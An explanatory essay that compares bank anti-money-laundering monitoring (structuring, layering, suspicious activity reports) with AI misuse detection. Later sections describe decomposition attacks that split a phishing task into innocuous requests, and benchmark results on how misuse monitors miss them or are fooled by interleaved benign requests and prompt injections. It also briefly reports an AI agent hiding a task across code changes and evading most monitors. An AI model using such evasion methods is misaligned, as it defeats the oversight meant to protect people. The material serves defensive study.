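# What anti-money-laundering red flags teach about detecting concealed intent in AI conversations

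## How banks and AI companies look for hidden intent

In anti-money-laundering (AML) monitoring, banks look for customers who pass criminal money through their accounts. Most countries require this by law, and banks have done it since around 1990. More recently, companies that run AI assistants have started similar work, usually called misuse detection, to find users who want help with something harmful but don't say so.

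Banks and AI companies can't observe a person's purpose, so they have to infer it from behaviour. A man who deposits $8,000 in cash may have sold a car or sold drugs, and the deposit slip would look the same in either case. Worried parents ask AI systems which cleaning products give off toxic gas when mixed, and so, occasionally, does someone who wants to hurt a flatmate. Much of the work is therefore comparing one act with other things the institution knows about the person, until an innocent explanation looks either likely or strained.

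### The three stages of laundering

Regulators usually divide money laundering into placement, layering and integration. The Central Bank of Samoa's *About ML* defines placement as putting criminal money into the financial system, layering as using multiple transactions to hide its origin, and integration as mingling it with legitimate money and assets.

Suppose a drug dealer has $60,000 in small notes and also owns a car wash. For four months he adds about $500 a day to the takings and deposits it all in the business's bank account, a step known as placement. ICAS's *AML Awareness* (2019), guidance from the Scottish chartered accountants' body, lists car washes among the businesses best suited to this, because they have few variable costs. By contrast, a restaurant that claimed twice as many diners would have to explain why it had not bought twice as much food.

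The car wash then pays invoices from a consulting company that the dealer also controls, which sends the money on to accounts in two other countries. This is layering. Its aim, according to Pakistan's securities regulator, the SECP, is to disguise the audit trail and the source and ownership of the funds. In the final stage, integration, the dealer uses money from one of the foreign accounts to buy a flat. When he sells it, he can account for the money as the proceeds of an ordinary property sale.

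Real cases are less tidy than this example. ICAS speaks of "usually two or three phases", and *The Process of Money Laundering*, a handbook chapter, points out that placement covers any move from the original cash into another form, a bank deposit being only the most familiar. Still, the example shows why detection is hard for any single bank. The car wash's bank sees cash and some invoices, and the bank that handles the flat purchase sees a company buying property, but neither sees a drug sale.

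### One case inside a bank

When the dealer opens the account, the bank carries out customer due diligence, which means checking who he is and what activity to expect from him. He says the car wash will bring in about $12,000 a month in cash, and the bank records this.

The next step is to monitor transactions. *The Future of Transaction Monitoring* (Redhead, 2021) draws on 63 interviews with people in compliance, regulation, law enforcement and related fields. It reports that software in most banks checks transactions in daily, weekly or monthly batches, after the money has moved. The software more often applies fixed rules, but it can also compare a customer's activity with the customer's own profile or with similar customers, or combine the two methods. *Suspicious Activity Reporting*, part of the FFIEC manual that US bank examiners use, gives examples of rules that flag cash transactions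 between $7,000 and $10,000, or many smaller ones of around $3,000 that add up to $30,000 over 15 days.

The car wash deposits about $6,000 a week, which triggers neither of those rules. But its monthly cash has risen from the expected $12,000 to $27,000, so a comparison with its profile produces an alert, an automatic notice that somebody needs to look. FFIEC also warns that an account's own history can mislead if the account has been abnormal all along. If the dealer had told the bank to expect $27,000 and inflated his takings from the first day, his history would look steady, and only a comparison with other car washes would show anything odd.

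In large banks the alert then passes through up to three levels of staff, as Redhead sets out:

- Level 1 analysts clear away the obvious mistakes. Here an analyst sees that the deposits have more than doubled and finds no note on file to explain it, so the alert goes up.
- Level 2 analysts check whether there are real grounds for concern, and may ask the customer or another bank for information. The analyst finds that nearby car washes show no such rise, and that much of the new money leaves for a consulting company.
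- Level 3 investigators have more experience, more time and more data. One of them discovers that the consulting company has the same address as the dealer, and recommends a report.

Staff at any level can close the case. Level 3 investigators can also send it back to the due diligence team to review the customer again. If they recommend a report, a senior officer or a committee makes the final decision.

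That report is the suspicious activity report (SAR), called a suspicious transaction report in many other countries. The bank has 30 days to file it, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. This period begins when the bank has properly reviewed the activity and concluded that it is suspicious, not when the alert appears. FFIEC explains that an inheritance, a gift or a property sale can raise a red flag simply because it does not fit the account's usual pattern. The bank must not tell the customer about the report. The bank decides whether to keep the account open, though law enforcement agencies sometimes ask it to.

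The SAR goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, which adds it to a very large database. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025*, 464 federal, state and local agencies can search the database through its main tool. Investigators often already have a name when they search. Of the investigations that the criminal branch of the US tax authority opened that year, 11.7% originated from a report under the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US anti-money-laundering law, while 88.6% had at least one such report connected with the main subject. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), a study by the US Congress's audit office, surveyed staff at six federal agencies. Staff who used the reports found them useful most often for identifying new subjects or expanding ongoing investigations. The report on the car wash may therefore go unread for a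 year, until a detective on a drugs case searches for the owner's name.

### The legal standard and the two kinds of report

How sure does the bank have to be? The answer is in a federal regulation, which the government's online edition of its rules carries under the heading *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*. A bank must report a transaction of at least $5,000 if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" any of the following:

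1. The money comes from illegal activity, or the transaction serves to disguise such money or to avoid a reporting requirement.
2. The customer has designed the transaction to evade the Bank Secrecy Act's rules.
3. The transaction has no apparent lawful purpose, or is not the sort this customer would normally make, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the available facts.

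"Has reason to suspect" widens the duty considerably, because a bank can break the rule without suspecting anybody if the facts it had gave grounds for suspicion. The third item is broader still. It does not mention crime, and it requires a report when the bank has looked into an oddity and cannot explain it. This is probably the ground that applies to the car wash. The bank has no evidence of drugs and does not need any. FFIEC states that banks have no obligation to investigate or confirm the underlying crime, which is a matter for law enforcement. It also calls the decision to file "an inherently subjective judgment" and tells examiners to concentrate on whether the bank has a sound process for deciding.

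The other main report is the currency transaction report (CTR), which banks file whenever one person's cash transactions exceed $10,000 in a day. Unlike a SAR, a CTR requires no judgement. If an honest supermarket deposits $14,000 in cash after a busy weekend, the bank generally files a CTR and does nothing further. The dealer's $6,000 deposits don't trigger a CTR, but they may well lead to a SAR. The $10,000 threshold is public, and some criminals keep their deposits below it. In fiscal 2025 FinCEN received 21.5 million CTRs and 4.8 million SARs.

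GAO reported a FinCEN analysis which found that doubling both reporting thresholds would have cut the number of currency transaction reports (CTRs) in 2018 by 65%, but the number of suspicious activity reports (SARs) by only 21%. Most CTRs therefore involved amounts not far above the threshold, while most SARs involved amounts well above theirs.

Both figures may change. *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (Roland, 2026) reported in July that members of Congress wanted a higher cash threshold, but a related rule proposal did not include one. *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that by mid-September the Treasury was considering raising the thresholds for both reports and taking into account how long a bank has known its customer.

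### Who writes the warning signs

Monitoring rules need a source. Somebody has to decide that a sudden rise in a car wash's cash deserves attention. Part of the answer is what Redhead calls "industry lore", and part is published guidance, which comes in two forms. A typology describes how criminals carry out a type of crime. A red flag is an observable sign that makes crime more likely without proving it. (People in the trade often use the two words interchangeably.)

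The main international source of anti-money-laundering guidance is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that the G7 countries created in 1989. FATF cannot impose laws, but it sets standards that its members write into their own rules, and it publishes guidance on particular crimes. In the United States, FinCEN has issued advisories since 1996, often with both typologies and red flags. An August 2025 advisory dealt with Chinese money laundering networks and their use by Mexico-based criminal organisations.

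US examiners also have a long general list, FFIEC's *Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing "Red Flags"*, which draws its terrorist-financing examples mainly from FATF guidance. Five entries, in paraphrase:

- A person regularly uses a cash machine to make several deposits that each fall below a set threshold.
- A shop's cash deposits follow a very different pattern from those of similar shops in the area.
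- Many small transfers come into an account, and almost all the money leaves at once for another city or country, in a way that does not fit the customer's business.
- A steel company starts dealing in paper products.
- A bank employee is reluctant to take a holiday.

FFIEC says that a red flag is not by itself evidence of criminal activity. A steel company may ship paper because it has diversified, and some people dislike taking holidays. Most of these signs also mean nothing until the bank compares them with something else it knows, such as the customer's trade or the neighbouring shops. The paper shipment is odd only because the bank has the customer on record as a steel company. The value of a red flag therefore depends heavily on the quality of the customer profile, and a bank that asked careless questions when it opened the account will get less from the list.

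### One case inside an AI company

*Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the procedure that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses for violence and related harms. It is the company's own account and includes no figures on how often any step goes wrong, but it explains the steps clearly enough to follow a case through them.

In a hypothetical case, a user spends three weeks complaining to ChatGPT about a former manager. He asks what sentence people usually get for assault and what time the company's offices open. Then he asks for help planning an encounter in which the manager gets hurt.

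The assistant makes the first check. OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence, and to answer neutral questions about violence without operational detail. So ChatGPT answers the question about sentencing and should refuse the plan. Banks have only a partial equivalent, because most of their monitoring happens after the transaction, although Redhead found a small but growing number of financial technology firms that hold suspect payments while they investigate. A refusal blocks only one request, and the man still has his account and can try again in other words.

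Automated detection runs separately from the assistant's own answer. OpenAI lists several tools: classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories such as "threat" or "harmless"; reasoning models, which can work through a conversation at greater length; blocklists; and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known prohibited files. A system that scores conversations for signs of harmful use is a misuse monitor. It does the same job as transaction monitoring in a bank, and both have trouble judging single acts. OpenAI observes that one message may seem harmless while a pattern within a long conversation, or across several, suggests something more worrying. For example, the question about opening hours is the most ordinary one in the conversation when read on its own.

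When the monitor flags the account, trained staff review the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any relevant behaviour over time. They do this because, as OpenAI acknowledges, automated systems may pick up a signal without fully capturing intent or nuance. A reviewer can dismiss the case as low risk, find a violation, or escalate it for closer review. In this invented case, the reviewer reads three weeks of grievance followed by a request for a plan, and finds a violation.

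OpenAI usually disables the user's account. It may also ban the user's other accounts, and it tries to stop the user from opening new ones. The user can appeal. OpenAI investigates a limited number of cases more deeply, using structured criteria to assess the level of risk, and notifies the police where it sees an imminent and credible risk to others.

At both banks and OpenAI, software flags cases and people then read them in context. A bank's process ends in a confidential report to the government. The customer may go on banking as before, and a launderer can go for years without learning that his bank reported him. OpenAI's process usually stays between the company and the user, who finds out at once because the account stops working. He then knows that something he did gave him away, and can try to avoid repeating it if he comes back under another name.

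### Three ways to score a detector

Both industries need to report how well their detection works, but they use similar words for different measures. To see the differences, suppose a bank has 90,000 innocent customers and 200 launderers, and its monitoring software flags 1,000 customers.

| | Launderers | Innocent customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 89,100 | 89,200 |
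| Total | 200 | 90,000 | 90,200 |

Recall is the share of harmful cases that the detector catches. Here it is 100 out of 200, or 50%.

The false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that the detector flags: 900 out of 90,000, or 1%.

The false discovery rate is the share of alerts that turn out to concern innocent people. That is 900 out of 1,000, or 90%.

The last two figures differ so much because one divides the 900 wrongly flagged people by all innocent customers and the other divides them by all alerts. The software flags only 1% of the bank's innocent customers, but those customers make up 90% of the alerts its analysts review. Much of the gap comes from the rarity of launderers. If there were 20 launderers instead of 200, and the software still caught half, it would flag 10 launderers and the same 900 innocent people. The false discovery rate would rise to about 99%, even though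 the software would be just as good at telling the two groups apart.

Compliance staff say "false-positive rate" when they mean the false discovery rate. Redhead gives the industry's definition as the proportion of alerts that investigators judge to be neither unusual nor suspicious. A compliance officer who quotes a false-positive rate of 90% is describing a bank like the one in the table, where the software flags only 1% of innocent customers.

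Banks report the share of their alerts that are false because they can calculate it from their own case files, taking their analysts' verdicts as correct. They can't calculate recall because they have no list of the launderers they missed. Researchers who test an AI misuse monitor can often run it on conversations they have already labelled as harmful or harmless, so they can report both recall and the false-positive rate in the strict sense, which is the share of harmless conversations that the monitor flags. A bank that reports 90% false alerts and an AI laboratory that reports a 1% false-positive rate may therefore have equally good detectors.

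## Structuring and harmful tasks split into small requests

The $10,000 threshold for a currency transaction report (CTR) applies to a single day's cash, so anyone who wants to avoid the report can split a large sum into smaller deposits, which bankers call structuring. The dealer with the car wash hardly needed to do this because he could mix his drug money with real takings. *Appendix G* of the FFIEC manual for US examiners, which covers structuring, explains that launderers who can't mix their cash with a real business's deposits and don't smuggle it abroad will probably have to structure it.

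Users of AI assistants can do something similar by splitting a harmful task into requests that each look harmless, which is called decomposition. Banks and AI companies both respond by judging the pieces together. This is simpler for banks because their pieces are sums of money, which can be added up.

### How banks look for structuring

FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting (Structuring)* (2005) describes two basic forms of structuring. In one, a customer deposits less than $10,000 in cash on each of several days. In the other, one or more customers make several transactions at one or more branches, on a single day or over a longer period.

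Splitting a single day's cash into smaller transactions often fails to avoid a CTR. According to FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a bank must add up the day's cash across all its domestic branches if it knows that the transactions are by or for the same person. Someone who deposits $6,000 at one branch in the morning and $5,000 at another in the afternoon will therefore normally trigger a CTR for $11,000. Cash from a Saturday or Sunday counts towards the next business day's total.

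The CTR rules don't require the bank to add up deposits from different business days, so it relies on monitoring software to connect them. The software groups cash by customer name or tax number, then looks for repeated amounts a little below $10,000 or smaller amounts that reach a large total within a set number of days. FFIEC mentions rolling 30-day reports, in which each new day replaces the oldest one, so a customer gains nothing by spreading deposits across the end of a month. It also gives an example of a badly chosen filter, which flags cash only when a day's total exceeds $10,000 and so misses the most common technique of staying slightly under that amount.

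Some people structure their cash before they reach the bank, by buying money orders or cashier's checks in several places and then depositing those. The bank can look for signs of this in the deposits, such as instruments with consecutive numbers, the same handwriting or the same small stamp. FFIEC suggests reviewing the bank's own sales of these instruments over 30, 60 or 90 days, since a shorter period may not show that one buyer keeps coming back.

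Each bank chooses its own monitoring settings, which FinCEN expects to fit the bank's products, locations and customers. A threshold that suits a rural savings bank would produce more alerts than a bank with hundreds of restaurant customers could review.

### The same deposits from a launderer and a shop

Suppose a bank flags any customer who makes at least three cash deposits of between $7,000 and $10,000 within 15 days, totaling $30,000 or more. This invented rule combines two of FFIEC's examples. In March 2026 a man who launders drug money and a woman who runs a busy butcher's shop both deposit cash.

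| Date | Launderer | Running total | Butcher's shop | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 2 March | $9,400 | $9,400 | $9,300 | $9,300 |
| Thursday 5 March | $8,900 | $18,300 | $9,100 | $18,400 |
| Monday 9 March | $9,600 | $27,900 | $9,500 | $27,900 |
| Thursday 12 March | $9,200 | $37,100 | $9,200 | $37,100 |

Neither customer exceeds $10,000 on any day, so the bank files no currency transaction report (CTR). Both running totals pass the $30,000 alert limit on 12 March, so both customers get an alert. Changing the limit would not distinguish them. A limit of $40,000 would miss both, and a limit of $25,000 would flag both on 9 March.

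The butcher's insurance covers at most $10,000 in cash on the way to the bank, so she goes twice a week. The deposits don't show this reason, but an analyst could learn it by asking her, and could check her takings against her meat purchases or other butchers' takings. FFIEC gives examiners a similar case, in which a customer deposits $9,900 on a Monday and the same amount that Wednesday. FFIEC advises the bank to look at the account's history and whatever else it knows about the customer rather than assume structuring.

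### When avoiding the report is the crime

US regulations define structuring by its purpose, as conducting cash transactions "in any manner" to evade the CTR requirement. The amounts can be any size, the customer can use one bank or several, and the money does not have to come from crime.

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). In October 1988, Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a $160,000 blackjack debt at a casino in Reno, Nevada. He later returned with $100,000 in cash. An official told him that the casino had to report cash transactions above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's check for the whole debt without reporting it. The casino then lent him a limousine and an employee to take him to local banks. The banks also had to report large cash transactions, so Ratzlaf bought several checks, each for less than $10,000 and each from a different bank.

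He was convicted at trial and received a fine and a prison sentence. He admitted that he had split the cash to avoid the reports, and prosecutors did not claim that he had obtained it unlawfully. The statute punished only people who broke it "willfully", and he argued that he had not known that splitting the cash was illegal. The Supreme Court agreed with him by five votes to four.

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote for the majority that structuring is "not inevitably nefarious". She imagined the owner of a small business who takes $9,500 to the bank twice a week, instead of more than $10,000 once, to lower her risk of a tax audit. Other people might fear that the bank's reports would attract burglars, or want to hide their wealth from a former spouse. At the hearing, the government's lawyers accepted that the business owner could face prosecution on their reading of the law. The Treasury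 had considered making banks tell customers about the ban on structuring but dropped the idea.

Congress reversed the result within the year. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring*, a guide for prosecutors, explains that the ruling had forced them to drop many pending cases because agents had generally not collected evidence that defendants knew the law. For offences completed after 23 September 1994, prosecutors need to prove only that the person acted to evade the report.

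Any of three people could therefore have made the deposits in the table. A launderer who wants to avoid the report commits structuring as well as laundering. A butcher who wants to avoid it because she dislikes tax inspectors commits structuring with honestly earned money. A butcher who makes the deposits to comply with her insurance terms has done nothing wrong.

### What agents found when they seized the money

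The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) audits the IRS, the US tax authority. TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017) examined cases in which the IRS's criminal branch had seized assets mainly for structuring. The agents had used civil forfeiture, which lets the government take property without convicting its owner.

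The auditors drew a random sample of 306 from 431 such investigations in fiscal years 2012 to 2014. They discarded five that did not fit their criteria and could not determine the source of the money in another 23. Of the remaining 278 cases, 252 (91%) involved money that was lawful as far as the auditors could establish, and 26 involved an illegal source or some other illegal activity. Agents had identified tax violations in 21 of the 252. In the other 231 cases, the owners forfeited $17.1 million. Most of the lawful money belonged to businesses that handle a lot of cash, such as shops, restaurants and petrol stations.

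TIGTA also reviewed warrant applications or similar documents for 235 investigations. Of these, 89% listed cash transactions between $9,000 and $10,000, and 86% listed transactions on consecutive days. But 29% also included transactions above $10,000, which suggests those customers were not always worried about reports. Only 3% drew on an interview with the owner before the seizure.

When agents did interview the owners, usually after taking the money, 54 out of 229 gave reasonable explanations, such as an insurance limit or the need to buy stock. In 43 of those 54 cases, TIGTA found no evidence that the agents had considered the explanation. Another 30 owners mentioned reasons such as bank fees, personal safety or the "hassle" of filling out forms. The last reason is close to a confession, because the law prohibits avoiding the form.

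The 91% comes from cases that agents had already selected, so it doesn't measure how often banks' structuring alerts are wrong. Some prosecutors' offices encouraged "quick hit" seizures that they could settle fast. A large drug case that included some structuring would probably have gone ahead on other charges and stayed out of the sample.

The deposit pattern seems to have worked fairly well for finding structuring, but it worked badly for finding drug dealers and fraudsters. In 141 of the 229 interviews, the owner both knew about the form and admitted keeping transactions under $10,000, though some of them may have had another reason for doing so. The IRS and its auditors at TIGTA disagreed about whether finding structuring was enough. The IRS objected that the law does not require the money to come from an illegal source, while TIGTA answered that the purpose of the seizure programme was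 to disrupt criminal enterprises.

By then the IRS had already announced, in October 2014, that it would stop seizing money from legal sources for structuring unless there were exceptional circumstances. Investigations involving such civil seizures fell from 171 in fiscal 2014 to 22 in fiscal 2015.

### What banks now have to report

Structuring still takes up a good deal of banks' time. The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, an industry survey of 19 large US banks, found that structuring accounted for 18% of alerts in 2017 at the banks that recorded alerts by type. Law enforcement agencies made follow-up inquiries about 3,545 of those banks' structuring reports. An inquiry shows only that an agency wanted to know more, and the customer could have been a drug dealer or someone like the butcher.

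Inflation makes the problem worse. The $10,000 threshold dates from 1972, and GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) notes that the Treasury has not adjusted it for inflation. Prices have risen severalfold since then, so a few days' takings at an ordinary shop now come close to what was once a very large amount of cash.

In October 2025, FinCEN and four other federal agencies jointly issued *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements*, which says that a bank does not have to file a suspicious activity report simply because a customer's transactions are at or near $10,000. The bank needs at least some reason to suspect that the customer designed the transactions to evade the CTR requirement. The agencies state that this does not change the law, so their decision to clarify it suggests that some banks had been reporting on the amounts alone.

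Banks must still have a programme designed to detect structuring, and they can keep using suitable automated filters, so both customers in the table would still trigger an alert on 12 March. If the analyst then finds only four deposits and a real butcher's shop, the bank can close the case. FinCEN says the bank doesn't have to document a decision not to file, and that a short statement will usually do if it chooses to.

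### Splitting a task within one conversation

Suppose an AI assistant can browse the web and send email. A user asks it, in four separate requests, to write a notice in the style of an IT department, make a sign-in page, collect staff email addresses from a company's website, and send the notice to those addresses. A filter that checks each request separately may allow all four. Together they look like phishing, which means tricking people into giving away their passwords, but they also look like a drill that a company might run to test its own staff.

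A sequential monitor is a misuse monitor that rescores the whole conversation so far each time a new message arrives. It is usually a language model instructed to judge what the tasks add up to. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested a version that gives a suspicion score from 1 to 10 after every message and flags the conversation once the score reaches a set threshold.

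In the phishing example, the scores after the four requests might be 1, 3, 5 and 8. A monitor with a threshold of 7 flags the fourth request, to send the notice, while one with a threshold of 5 flags the third, for staff addresses. The lower threshold gives the company more time to act, but it also flags more people who are planning a drill.

The sequential monitor in these tests comes from work by Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues in 2025. They took harmful tasks for AI agents, divided each into steps that seemed harmless, and had people check the results. They found that monitors became worse at recognising the task when unrelated harmless requests came between the steps. The dealer gained roughly the same advantage by mixing drug money with the car wash's takings. They counted any flag up to the request that made the harmful goal achievable as correct, so a monitor that flagged the first request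 got full credit.

### How well the monitors did

Pramod and colleagues thought a monitor should also have to flag the task at the right time. Their October 2026 benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts. It uses 582 harmful tasks from Chen's team, each split into 3 to 13 requests, and 583 harmless tasks that also come in steps. The harmless tasks serve the same purpose as the butcher's shop in the table, because without them a monitor could get a high score by flagging anyone who works in stages. Other transcripts mix harmless requests into the harmful tasks, show the assistant refusing, or contain prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in something the assistant reads, such as an email.

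The researchers tried 17 monitor configurations. Four of them, all running on Google's Gemma 4 model, gave these results on the split tasks:

| Monitor | What it scores | AUC | Recall | First flag at the right time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-message | The assistant's latest message, seen alone | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| Sequential | The intent of all the tasks so far | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
| Sequential, action version | The assistant's latest action, in the light of the whole conversation | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
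| Extract-and-evaluate | Passages that a first model picks out of the conversation | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

AUC, or "area under the curve", is the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful conversation a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect monitor 1, so 0.95 is strong. For recall, a flag at any point in the conversation counts, and the threshold may flag at most 10% of the harmless conversations. That limit is generous compared with the earlier example, where the bank flagged only 1% of its innocent customers.

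The single-message monitor did better than the comparison with structuring would suggest. It caught 78% of the harmful tasks without seeing any of the earlier conversation, so many of them were detectable from just one of the assistant's messages, whereas a single deposit of $9,400 reveals almost nothing. Reading the whole conversation improved detection further in this benchmark.

The last column depends on what the researchers call the harm window. It opens when the assistant first commits to doing something harmful and closes when it carries out the step that completes the overall goal. In one of their transcripts, the assistant commits to sending a phishing email at message 25. It then collects passwords, logs in, and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68, which closes the window. A first flag at message 1 would be too early, and one at message 71 would come after the data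 had been sent.

On split tasks, the best monitor put its first flag inside the window only half the time, and the sequential monitor did so one time in six. Nearly all the misplaced flags came too early. The researchers inspected 21 of them and found that they often fell on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. In one case, nothing in the conversation up to that point was harmful.

These results depend partly on where the window opens. Most of the sequential monitor's early flags fell on the user's message just before the assistant acted, and a company that wants to stop a phishing attack might be happy with that. Allowing a margin of four messages before the window improved the results of five monitors by 14 to 27 percentage points, although even then none of the five can have reached 80%. The position of the window is also uncertain. An AI model marked where each one opened, and when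 different models rated 40 of the transcripts, they chose exactly the same message in only 67.5% of cases.

Still, early flags give reviewers little evidence to judge. A reviewer who opens the phishing case after the second request sees a notice and a sign-in page, and may reasonably close it. Banks tend to have the opposite problem with structuring, because several deposits must arrive before there is a pattern to flag, and by then the money is already in the account.

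The figures probably overstate how well the monitors perform. The researchers chose the thresholds for the timing results using the same conversations they scored, and fixing the thresholds in advance lowered the Gemma results by about 12 points on average. One model wrote all the assistant's replies and simulated all the websites and emails. The researchers acknowledge that good results on the benchmark don't show how a monitor would cope with someone deliberately trying to evade it.

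### Refusals and hidden instructions

The monitors often flagged conversations in which the assistant had refused to help. Pramod and colleagues copied harmful conversations but ended each copy with a refusal at the first harmful step. On most of the models they tried, monitors that scored the assistant's actions flagged between 28% and 48% of these copies. They count these flags as false positives because the assistant did nothing harmful.

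A bank would look at this differently, since the structuring rules cover attempts. In 40% of the seizure documents TIGTA reviewed, agents relied partly on interviews with bank staff. A teller might remember, for example, that a customer took some of the cash back when the total went over $10,000. A company that wants to know which users mean harm probably should not ignore requests its assistant has refused, though it can if it only wants to prevent harmful actions.

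Prompt injections exposed a different weakness in the sequential monitor. Its AUC fell to 0.52, barely above chance, because it checked the tasks for harmful intent and the users had asked for nothing wrong. The version that scored the assistant's latest action reached 0.985, and its AUC on split tasks was less than 0.01 below the original's. A monitor can therefore detect some kinds of misuse well without inferring anyone's intent, but a bank looking for structuring has to infer the customer's purpose, because that purpose makes the deposits illegal.

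### Requests do not add up like dollars

If the launderer in the table had skipped any one of his four deposits, he would still have put about $28,000 into the bank. But in a harmful task, a missing step may make the rest useless, or it may be something the user can easily look up. Pramod and colleagues define a decomposition attack as a set of requests that together achieve a harmful goal, though none does alone. The monitor has no running total to compare with a limit, so it has to estimate where the conversation is going.

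Showing the monitor more of the conversation may not be enough to detect a split task. In a 2026 study by Hills and colleagues, an AI agent spread a hidden task over several changes to a piece of software. Monitors given more of the history missed it, and only one that tracked growing suspicion caught it. Tasks that a user spreads over several accounts are even harder to detect, because no single conversation contains them.

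Banks also benefit from having a fixed threshold. People who know the threshold is $10,000 and want to avoid the report tend to keep their deposits just below it, so the filters look for deposits of that size. The threshold also gave Congress something definite to legislate about, since a customer can know about the report and try to evade it. AI companies have no equivalent figure. Someone who splits up a harmful task has no reason to make the requests any particular size, so a monitor has no pattern like repeated $9,000 deposits to look for.

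Splitting a task into small requests is also far more common in AI conversations than splitting cash deposits is at a bank. Few customers have $9,000 in cash to deposit twice a week, so a structuring filter narrows the search to cash businesses and a few people whose deposits need explaining. If an AI company treated a series of small requests as a red flag, it would hardly narrow its search, because people normally use its product this way. Someone planning a wedding asks about venues, then invitations, then seating. A programmer asks for a function, then a test, then a correction when the test fails.

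## Layering and activity spread across accounts

Once the dealer's cash is in the car wash's account, he has to get it back in a form he can spend. In the first example, he sent it to a consulting company at his own address, and an investigator noticed. A more careful launderer would use more accounts and give every payment an ordinary purpose. A bank that examined those accounts one at a time would probably miss the layering.

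People who misuse AI systems can divide their work among accounts in much the same way. Banks can find the connections more easily because they record the sender and recipient of every transfer. If someone copies an answer from one AI account and uses it in another, the AI company has no such record and has to infer the connection from other evidence.

### Seven ordinary accounts

Suppose the dealer told his bank from the start to expect $27,000 a month in cash, so his takings no longer trigger an alert. The car wash employs four of his friends, who rent flats from a letting company. The letting company hires a repair firm, and other friends of the dealer run both companies.

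| Account | Money in each month | Payment to the next account | What an analyst sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car wash | $27,000, mostly cash | $11,200 in wages to four workers | A business paying its staff |
| Each worker (four accounts) | $2,800 | $1,600 in rent | A tenant with an expensive flat |
| Letting company | $30,000 from 20 tenants | $6,100 for repairs | A landlord looking after its building |
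| Repair firm | $40,000 from several clients | $5,900 to the dealer, marked "loan repayment" | A firm paying off a debt |

Every month, $5,900 of the $11,200 that the car wash pays in wages comes back to its owner, and there was never a loan. None of these accounts looks odd on its own, so an analyst who opened only one of them could reasonably close the case.

A bank can look for a network like this by comparing customers' details. Its software might find that all four workers opened their accounts on the same phone, and that the letting company and the car wash gave the same contact number. Shared owners and home addresses can link accounts too. But each match is weak evidence. A manager may have helped new staff open accounts, and two small businesses may use the same bookkeeper. An accountant's office can be the official address of 200 companies that have nothing else in common.

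The bank can also follow the money through four payments, from the car wash to a worker, then to the letting company, then to the repair firm and finally to the dealer. A loop that ends with the owner is much harder to explain than a shared phone.

Tracing payments is difficult because most of them are irrelevant. If every account pays 30 others, there are 30 payments to check at the first step, 900 at the second and 810,000 at the fourth. Many of those paths run through an electricity supplier or a supermarket, which connects almost any two customers in the city. So it makes sense to ignore accounts that everybody pays and to look for payments of similar size made close together. Here the four workers pay $6,400 in rent, $6,100 goes out for repairs a few days later, and $5,900 reaches the dealer soon after. The bank can narrow the search further by starting only from accounts that share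 a phone or an address.

### When the accounts are at different banks

All this assumes one bank holds all the accounts. If the car wash and its workers use Bank A, the letting company uses Bank B, and the repair firm and the dealer use Bank C, no bank can see the whole loop. Two sections of the USA PATRIOT Act, a 2001 counter-terrorism law, help address this problem.

Section 314(a) lets law enforcement agencies ask financial institutions, through FinCEN, to look for accounts and transactions of people they reasonably suspect of money laundering or terrorism. FinCEN reports that 114 agencies made 1,065 of these requests about 6,883 subjects in fiscal 2025, and all but 58 of the requests concerned money laundering. The programme reached 13,887 institutions and produced 64,259 positive responses, about nine for each subject. If a detective already suspected the dealer, a request would show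 that the dealer had accounts at both Bank A and Bank C, and the detective could then trace the money inwards from both ends of the chain.

Section 314(b) lets registered institutions share information with one another to identify possible money laundering or terrorism, even if the police haven't named a suspect. Taking part is voluntary, and *FinCEN Expands Section 314(b) Information-Sharing Guidance to Incorporate Fraud*, a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the law protects participants from liability for what they share. An analyst at Bank A could therefore ask Bank B what the letting company does with its rent, and Bank B could ask Bank C a similar question.

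In guidance issued in June 2026, FinCEN clarified that banks can use these exchanges for suspected fraud and can share information in real time (Willkie, 2026). A bank may also warn another bank about somebody who isn't yet a customer there, according to McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b)*, which helps when a launderer loses an account at one bank and applies for one at another. Banks still may not share suspicious activity reports (SARs) or reveal that they exist, so Bank A can tell Bank B about the wages and the rent but not that it has reported them.

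More than 7,200 institutions had registered under section 314(b) in fiscal 2025, about half the number that section 314(a) reached. FinCEN counted over 65,480 SARs that mentioned information shared under section 314(b), around 1.4% of all SARs filed that year. They came from about 1,690 institutions. Institutions share information more often than these figures show, because an exchange that clears a customer produces no report. Still, the great majority of reports seem to rest on what one institution could see by itself.

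### An espionage campaign in ordinary-looking pieces

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude, detected a hacking operation that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broken into a handful of them. Anthropic describes the case in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

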